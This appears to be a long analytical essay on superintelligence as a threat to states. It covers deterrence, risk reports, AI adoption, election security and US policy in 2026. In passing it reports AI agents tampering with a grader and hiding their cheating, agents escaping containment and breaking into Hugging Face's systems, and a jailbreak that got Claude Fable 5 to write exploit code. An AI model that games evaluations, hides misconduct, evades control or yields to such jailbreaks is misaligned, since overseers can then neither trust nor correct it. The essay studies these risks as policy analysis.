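States mostly keep one another in check by threatening retaliation. In the simplest model, an attacker holds back if

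probability of punishment × loss from punishment > gain from attacking

An AI system could be harder to deter than a government, which has cities, an army and its hold on power to lose. An AI has no territory or citizens, and if a thousand copies share a goal, destroying one hardly affects the system. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a 2025 paper from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet describe an uncontrolled AI as a new class of threat actor. They argue that sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might stop working against it once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power. They acknowledge that such a system may be unlikely in the near term.

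AI agents can still take consequences into account. In July one agent dropped a plan to tamper with the grading because it estimated that the plan was more likely to ruin its result than to improve it. This was a form of deterrence, and it worked because the agent still had a score to lose. Most of the agents that sacrificed themselves believed they had already failed, so there was nothing left to threaten them with. When the other agents expected a strict grader, they looked for ways to hide their cheating instead of giving it up.

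To deter an AI, a state would therefore have to know what the AI was trying to achieve and be able to prevent it. A rival government's goals are usually obvious, but an escaped agent's might take weeks to work out and could be as odd as satisfying a grader that did not exist.

Governments have two better options than threatening the AI itself. They can secure their systems so that break-ins fail, which works whether or not the intruder can be deterred. They can also threaten the people responsible for the AI, since a company like OpenAI has offices, money and executives who can be imprisoned. Fines and liability give a company a reason to keep its agents contained, but they don't stop a model that has already escaped or one that an anonymous user downloaded and left running.

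### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made the most detailed public case that AI models were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe of this kind. It argued that Anthropic's models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that testing would probably have revealed severe and widespread misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from what testing missed. But Anthropic had become less confident, and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

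In October, METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but cut nothing from it.

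It matters a great deal which reason carries the weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1% chance that it could do catastrophic harm if it had them, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail. The risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. If the next models are capable enough to raise the 1% to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is 50 times higher, even though neither their goals nor the safeguards have got any worse. (The figures are only an illustration.)

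METR's judgment suggests that no AI was about to overpower a government in the summer of 2026. But it is poor support for the view that the danger will stay small, because developers are working hard to remove the limits on capability that kept it small. In a separate November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

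### An agent in the ministry

Suppose a consultancy asks an AI agent to compare waiting times at every hospital in a country. The agent delivers an excellent report, but to fill gaps in the published figures it breaks into the health ministry's internal network, copies two million patient records and knocks out the appointments system for two days.

The consultancy and the company that built the agent will call this an accident. Nobody wanted it, and the useful response is to follow aviation, where investigators get all the records, everyone learns the cause and other operators fix the same fault. That approach depends on honest reporting, and people are more likely to report honestly if they don't expect to go to prison for it. But calling the failure an accident becomes less convincing if it keeps happening for a known reason. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages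 and getting onto the internet, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not understand what it meant.

If the break-in was a crime, prosecutors would have to identify who committed it. American law, for example, punishes a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, but the consultant only intended to get a report. The agent may have written that the ministry was off limits before it broke in. That would be damning evidence against a human, but no court can try or jail an agent. Prosecutors would have to show that the company or the consultancy had been reckless, perhaps by removing a safeguard or ignoring a warning. A conviction could make other companies more careful, but also slower to admit what their agents had done.

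Treating an AI agent's intrusion as an attack would bring in the army and the intelligence services, and might lead the state to blame the wrong country. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. A ministry that lost its appointments system during a border crisis would spend those five days wondering whether the neighbouring country was responsible. International law generally holds a state responsible for a private company's conduct only if the state directed or controlled it, so retaliation against the agent's home country would probably be unlawful as well as pointless. The victim would have a stronger complaint if that country knew about the agent and did nothing.

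In the first hours the ministry can't know which of these it is dealing with, and it doesn't need to. It should cut off the intruder as it would a hostile army's hackers, because a persistent agent will also look for another way in. It should also hold off accusing anyone. Once it has traced the agent, it can ask the consultancy to cancel the job. If the agent stops, investigators, insurers and perhaps a prosecutor can handle the rest.

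In the worse outcome, the consultancy cancels the job but the agent carries on from computers that nobody can identify. It then makes sense to treat the breach as an attack, even though there is no attacker to negotiate with or retaliate against. Generous and colleagues want governments to prepare for this by setting up dedicated teams and resources, and by studying rogue AI on a machine with no outside connection. They also want more secrecy about how defenders detect intruders, since today's models learn from the published methods. None of these measures would help a ministry that did not know about the agent in its network, as Australia's government apparently did not for about three months.

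## Why capability may not become power over institutions

The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal gained no influence over health policy. An AI system can be very capable and still have little effect on who governs a country, because people first have to build it into products, buy those products and reorganise their work around them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect this to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt, contrary to the fourth premise. Their argument is persuasive about harms from the ordinary use of AI, but much less so about attacks.

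### Four stages, each with its own delays

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society as those did, over decades and with people choosing how to use it. They call this the median outcome but do not put a probability on it.

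They divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. The table adapts a summary from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which use software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability and the last few unsolved problems |
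| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety worries |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisational change, laws and norms |

The last stage is usually the slowest. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes how factories once ran on a single steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. It took about 40 years to learn to send power wherever a machine needed it and to arrange the factory around an assembly line. The new arrangement also required new ways of hiring and training workers, and new labour laws.

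Public bodies can be slower still. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. They also reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that newer methods can fail in ways nobody foresaw. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

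Some delays come from the physical world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement required more driving on real roads, and developers could not safely speed this up by putting thousands of unreliable cars on the road. An AI studying how a new tax affects people would likewise have to wait for people to pay it.

### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence brings a matching increase in power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans have become far more powerful over the past few thousand years mostly through better tools and organisations, and they can use AI as another tool. A tax inspector's power comes from the law and from most people's willingness to obey it, so an AI would not gain the right to collect taxes by understanding them far better than the inspector does.

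But some people do gain power by being unusually clever or persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful, since in the British experiments AI beat professional canvassers at getting people to donate. The sums were tiny, though, so the prediction might still hold for larger sacrifices.

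The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, makes the most detailed criticism of their view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that there is a limit to how well anyone can forecast or persuade, but sees no reason to think the best humans have already reached it. It argues by analogy that someone who had met only the people of one village could not have guessed how charismatic Ronald Reagan would be.

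The two sides also disagree about whether people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can, by testing a system before using it, monitoring it, and giving it access only to what its job requires. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are useful while AI is close to human level, but it compares defending against a hostile superintelligence to defending against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which a good password would not stop. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents also check whether their own staff are loyal, and alignment serves roughly the same purpose for AI.

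The attack on Hugging Face gives each side some support. OpenAI failed to contain agents that were far from superintelligent, but its usual safeguards made such behaviour much rarer in later tests. Control can apparently work quite well when a company chooses to apply it. This is less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that control doesn't seem particularly hard.

### The fastest adopters

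The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT a question between patients without anyone's permission. Some companies are also less careful than hospitals. In July 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". X soon put Grok back into service, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

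Even if institutions adopt AI slowly on average, a few may still make very risky decisions. Suppose 200 government agencies each have a 2% chance this year of giving a vital job to an AI system that is not ready for it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The mistake might be disastrous for that agency's country, but it would not endanger the other 199 agencies unless they depended on the same system.

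In the *AI 2027* scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies have few rules to slow them down and know their own models well. Armed forces usually buy slowly, but they fear falling behind. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and by 2026 the American military was using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran. This adoption was fast, but it belongs to the third stage, because an army that buys an AI to analyse intelligence has not yet reorganised itself so that it could fight without its officers.

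Future AI might also remove some of the delays itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the argument that highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. Factory owners in the 1890s had to work out for themselves how to rearrange a factory around electricity. An AI could design the new arrangement, write the software that connects it to the old machines and train the staff. In AISI's hacking tests, the newest models already built or repaired the tools they needed.

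Narayanan argues that much of the work AI leaves to people is not technical. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he divides office work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI has greatly shortened the second part for programmers, but a person still has to choose the problem and answer for the product. Mounk objects that new companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and need far fewer such people.

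New companies can drive out old ones that adapt too slowly, but nobody can set up a rival supreme court that decides cases faster. The law determines who may sentence a defendant or certify an election, and changing it usually takes a vote. War is the main exception, because a rival state can punish an army that adapts too slowly.

### Adoption, jobs and output so far

Many people use AI, but the available statistics leave room for disagreement about how deeply it has changed their work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Figures for doctors vary even more. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often for tasks such as typing up dictated notes, and only about 12%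 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

AI use inside government also seems to be common. In a survey that the AI Futures Project reported in 2025, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. That figure counts officials who use AI to tidy up an email together with any who let it decide who gets a pension, and only the second use would raise constitutional concerns.

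AI's economic effects were still modest in 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson's account that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

Programming is the best place to look for larger effects, because AI is most capable there and adoption has been fastest. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their customers are better off. He told Mounk that the number of software engineers was still growing, perhaps a little more slowly.

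Weak economic effects are also to be expected early on, even from a technology that later transforms the economy. Electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900, and the large gains in productivity came mostly in the 1920s. A statistician in 1900 could not have told from the 5% figure whether large gains would follow.

The record of predictions gives better evidence of the gap between capability and its effects. In November 2025 both camps signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which predicted that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The forecast about jobs has held up so far, but the one about science already looks far too cautious. The philosopher Dan Williams recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that, a year after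 that statement, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician contributed to the proof, so Claude's work was not fully independent, but few people would have expected even that.

An older forecast, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, went wrong in a similar way. It described how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate and say Kokotajlo conceded that those about social effects were mostly wrong. This supports their central claim that one cannot infer the effects of AI from its abilities.

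These statistics are poor measures of the danger to a government. The attack on Britain's benefits system in November 2026 took services offline for days, and it did not require any rise in productivity. A president planning a coup would care about a few thousand jobs in the police and army, too few to affect the national employment figures.

### Attackers need not wait

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption does not protect anyone from an attacker, who "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, without training or committee approval. The risk depends on whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand the damage. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government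 agencies will be in real danger.

AI can therefore harm institutions whether or not they use it. Hackers can use it to break into a ministry, a fraudster can use it to imitate a minister's voice, and an AI agent can end up in a government network while working on something else. A company or faction could also secretly use a model far better than anything on the market. The four stages give society time to respond partly because everyone can see the products and learn from early mistakes, which wouldn't be possible with a secret model. Both camps agree in the Asterisk statement that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

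Some attackers still face physical limits. For example, an attacker may learn from AI how to make a biological weapon, but also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Persuasion also needs an audience, which most foreign influence campaigns have failed to find.

Other routes do require adoption. A ruler can't replace soldiers with obedient robots until the robots exist in large numbers, and a hidden loyalty in an AI model can't harm the state until a ministry installs the model. The slow displacement of citizens and officials is itself a form of adoption. Even the plan to disarm a nuclear rival depends on the attacker's factories adopting AI and robots very quickly.

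The routes open to a superintelligence today lead mainly to theft and disruption, while most routes to lasting control over a state depend on institutions adopting AI. But disruption could speed up adoption. After an attack shut down its benefits system for a week, even a government that had been cautious about AI might decide that human staff were too slow to defend its networks and give an AI control of them without much testing.

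### How an election could fail

A lot has to go wrong before a computer intrusion gives attackers power over an institution, as the hack of Britain's Electoral Commission illustrates. Hackers got into the commission's systems in August 2021 and stayed until October 2022. They could read its email and the details of about 40 million voters, partly because the commission had not installed available patches. They did not change any election result, since British voters mark paper ballots and local officials count them by hand.

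Suppose attackers with a very capable AI want to install the losing candidate in a country that votes on paper but publishes its totals through a central computer. They first have to break into that computer. The election commission's technical staff could stop them by patching it, but if the commission is careless, current models might well be able to break in.

Next, the attackers have to change the published totals without anyone noticing. In May 2014 hackers planted software in the systems of Ukraine's election commission that would have shown a far-right candidate winning the presidency. Staff found it less than an hour before the results were due, but Russian state television still announced the false result. If the staff had missed the software, party observers who had written down the totals at their polling stations could have exposed the fraud.

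The paper ballots must then fail to correct the result. Say there are 10,000 polling stations and the attackers have altered the totals at 1,000 of them. Inspectors choose 50 stations by throwing dice and recount the paper. The chance that they miss every altered station is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. If the election was so close that altering 100 stations was enough, the chance of missing them all would be about 60%, and the inspectors would have to check about 450 stations to be 99% sure of finding one. More intelligence doesn't help the attackers much here, because nobody can predict the dice. It is a good example of the limits outside the AI system that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The check works only if there is paper, somebody actually opens the boxes, and the people guarding them are honest.

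For a false election result to stand, the courts must also refuse to act on the evidence. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election of August 2017 after finding serious irregularities, and it counted the electoral commission's failure to give full access to its servers against the commission. Finally, the police and army have to enforce the false result. After Venezuela's election in July 2024, opposition volunteers published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, showing that their candidate had won about twice as many votes as Nicolás Maduro. Maduro still began a new term in January 2025 because the electoral council, the supreme court and the army supported him.

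AI could therefore already do much of the work in the first two steps. The last three depend mostly on people, unless the state has let AI count the ballots, summarise evidence for judges and command the police. Human officials don't guarantee that institutions will hold, since the outcome in Venezuela required no advanced AI.

An attacker that only wanted chaos would have an easier job. It could alter the totals clumsily enough for everyone to find out, then hope that half the country also rejected the recount. The commission's best response would be to recount the paper ballots in front of both parties, which would take days but could be done without understanding how the attack worked.

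### Whether the argument survives a sudden jump

In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the normal technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. In September he added that human control could break down in a fully closed loop, where AI improves itself without people. He thinks regulators should pay more attention to that loop than to how much computing power a company uses.

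This position is more cautious than the one he and Kapoor took in 2025. In their guide to the framework, they said it would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. They conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded. In the joint statement with the *AI 2027* group, they agreed that if AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything arrived and came into use within a decade, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

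The fourth premise should be judged on the assumption that ASI has arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident mainly because they do not expect this to happen soon, so someone who accepts the first premise can't simply adopt their optimism about institutions. That leaves the obstacles that would slow even an ASI, such as dice, paper, factories and people who refuse to cooperate.

How much AI changes while an institution decides what to do may also matter more than whether progress is discontinuous. The AI Futures Project does not predict a discontinuity, but notes that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast. A parliament might need two years to pass a difficult law, which could be out of date when it takes effect. In those two years, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 11-fold at METR's older doubling rate and about 100-fold at the recent one.

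### Wrong about speed, right about direction

Williams leans towards scepticism, but he thinks even the best sceptical arguments still allow for great change. He divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Arguments about bottlenecks and slow adoption suggest that these changes will be slower, smaller or more uneven, but not that AI will stop improving or leave society much as it is. Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time.

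One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare. This is a sensible starting assumption, but it can mislead if held for too long. The AI Futures Project recalls the argument over COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some people extrapolated from rising case numbers and others relied on the fact that most outbreaks stay small. Sceptics have also underestimated AI before. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

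The claim that ASI is a *near-term* threat, though, also depends on speed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the deepest changes take decades, a takeover of a well-run state by 2031 is very unlikely, even if those who predict one are right about the direction of change. Williams's point is stronger for a government that plans beyond 2031. It must decide now whether to keep paper ballots, which army jobs to reserve for people, and whether a ministry can still work without its AI supplier. These choices become harder to reverse once the old staff and equipment have gone.

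Slow change helps institutions only if they use the time. Narayanan himself told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up after social media began to have massive effects on society. A government that responded to AI at that pace, starting in 2026, would not be ready until the late 2030s.

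## What governments do about the threat and what it costs

A government that wants to respond to superintelligence quickly can call it a national security threat, which brings money, secrecy and legal powers that ordinary policy lacks. The fifth premise holds that calling it one now does more good than harm. Whether that is true depends heavily on the response, which could range from repairing hospital computers to bombing a rival's data centres. The US government's general policy on new models in 2026 was mild, but twice that year it used national security powers against a single AI company.

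### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Scholars call this move securitisation. In the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how it works. Someone with authority declares that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience agrees, officials can take measures that people would reject in normal politics. Securitisation doesn't depend on whether the threat is real, so a government can securitise an imaginary danger or ignore a deadly one.

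Wæver thought governments should usually keep problems in ordinary politics, where opponents can object. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of AI. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they name three features that make an intervention extraordinary: acting on expected rather than demonstrated harms, restricting people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal lawmaking process. They think a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

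Governments can treat ASI as a threat in at least five ways, and most real policies mix several.

| Response | What the government does | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Speeds up AI development in its own country | It can win safely and will use the lead well |
| Threatening sabotage | Warns rivals that it will disable any project close to ASI | It can detect such a project and reach it |
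| Nonproliferation | Limits who can get dangerous models, chips or methods | Others cannot soon build or copy the same thing |
| Prohibition | Bans the development of ASI, usually by treaty | States can check that the others comply |
| Preparation | Repairs weak systems, monitors AI and plans for failures | Society can survive the first blow |

### Racing to build it first

The best argument for racing is that a country with a long lead has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States would use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show when this could work. Each team has an ability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and it then avoids disaster with probability *s*.

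Suppose the leader has an ability of 3 and its rival has an ability of 2.4 and takes no precautions. The leader wins only if it keeps its level of precaution, *s*, below 0.6, which leaves at least a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could take almost every precaution and still win. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead is valuable, but it also shows how dangerous a close race is, and Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

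Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead in AI to work on safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether an ASI would share human aims. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to attack as it falls behind, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a war without unacceptable damage. An American monopoly on ASI could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

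In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief that makes a race to ASI attractive also makes it dangerous. If ASI would let its owner dominate everyone else, a rival that knows this has a powerful reason to stop the leader by force. If ASI would not be decisive, there is less to fear from the rival but also much less to win. This is a strong argument against racing for dominance, but a weaker one against only trying to keep up, because it does not show that either side would be safe if it stopped while the other continued.

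Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could end in war. States can count missiles by satellite but can't measure AI capability that way, so both sides might expect to win. Each would also be tempted to let AI make faster decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system known as "dead hand" to help it retaliate if a strike killed its leaders, and a state falling behind might want something similar. Taiwan is another possible cause of war, because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

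There are also reasons to think leaders would hold back. Many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The other great danger is loss of control. A race leaves less time for safety research, makes companies and governments more secretive, and discourages the two countries from working together on safety. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. More competitors also make it more likely that one of them will be reckless. A 2020 survey found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, and some of the people running them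 dismissed safety concerns altogether.

### The missile gap

Countries can also start a race by mistake. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. The United States was ahead but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

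Rendall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks something similar is happening now. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from government contracts and lighter regulation, just as the US Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missiles. The US government has not always acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

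The comparison is limited because the Soviet missile force barely existed in 1961, whereas Chinese companies do make models that come close to the best American ones. It is unclear whether China's leaders want to reach ASI first, and satellite images cannot settle that question. If they believe the United States is racing, they may feel they have to race too.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

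Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the great powers to deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival getting close to dominance would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as spoiling the rival's training runs. It could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expected this, none would gain from a sudden attempt at dominance.

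The plan is attractive partly because it does not need a treaty or much trust. But deterrence works best when everyone can recognize the act being deterred. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while the start of an intelligence explosion might look from outside like ordinary business success at a software company. A state that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on weak signs would mean sabotaging its rivals all the time.

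Sabotage may also only delay an AI project. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a secret weapons programme much larger than what it had before. An AI company could restore a damaged model from a backup and spread its chips over more sites, making them harder to spy on. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and the next step would be an air strike on a nuclear-armed state. The threat of sabotage might still make leaders less confident of winning a race, but it would be reckless to depend on it as the main protection against ASI.

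### The June order and the ban on Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that is mostly a preparation measure. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence for a new model.

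Trump also gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would work together to find and fix software flaws. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get easier access to defensive tools. Trump provided no new money in the order, however, and told officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had any to spare.

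An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days with each model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. It also notes that the government will help choose the trusted partners but has published no criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, warned that officials could use this discretion against companies in conflict with the administration.

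On the day of the order, OpenAI called on the government to go further and require testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's motives were mixed, because compulsory reviews would favour large, rich companies and might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

Ten days after ruling out compulsory licences, the US government used export controls to force an AI model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.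 The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompt got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same task, and all of them could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks some harmless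 programming requests that previously got through.

The ban had all three of the extraordinary features that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also cut off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. American organisations began to regain access after two weeks, but foreign partners waited longer.

In the government's defence, officials could not have known on 12 June how serious the problem was. If the prompt had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, an 18-day pause would have done little harm compared with the risk. Most of the public evidence that the flaw was minor comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. The more convincing criticism is that nobody knew beforehand what would trigger a ban or how to end one. Even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it acts under a clear and transparent law.

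The voluntary scheme also looks less voluntary after the ban. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, so it would have found the request hard to refuse. It said the restriction should not become the long-term default.

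### Why nonproliferation is harder for AI than for uranium

Kimi K2.7, one of the models that could reproduce Fable 5's code, is Chinese, so American export controls could not have restricted access to it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting the spread of AI is difficult in general. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and even military confrontation, and it has worked as well as it has because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to make. The main methods for building AI, however, are public, and rivals match the best models within months.

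They accept limits on chip exports as a modest measure. But a government that seriously wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones, and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. They recall that in the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

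Encryption turned out to protect far more people than it endangered, but that might not be true of a model that could break into most networks. Delaying attackers' access to such a model by a few months also has some value. Suppose a country's hospitals have 1,000 serious software flaws and repair 1% of the remaining ones each month. In a six-month delay, they would repair about 59. If money and AI tools raised the monthly rate to 10%, they would repair about 469 in the same time. Nonproliferation is therefore most useful when a government is also spending heavily on repairs, which Narayanan and Kapoor think should come first.

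### The security powers used against Anthropic

The US government had already used other security powers against Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. His department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations.

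On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The court also pointed out that only days before the ban, Hegseth had been ready to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and that his department kept negotiating with the company after it.

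The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation a month later, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the wording of the laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an adversary, while the one in Washington covers any person who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage and that contractors will now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

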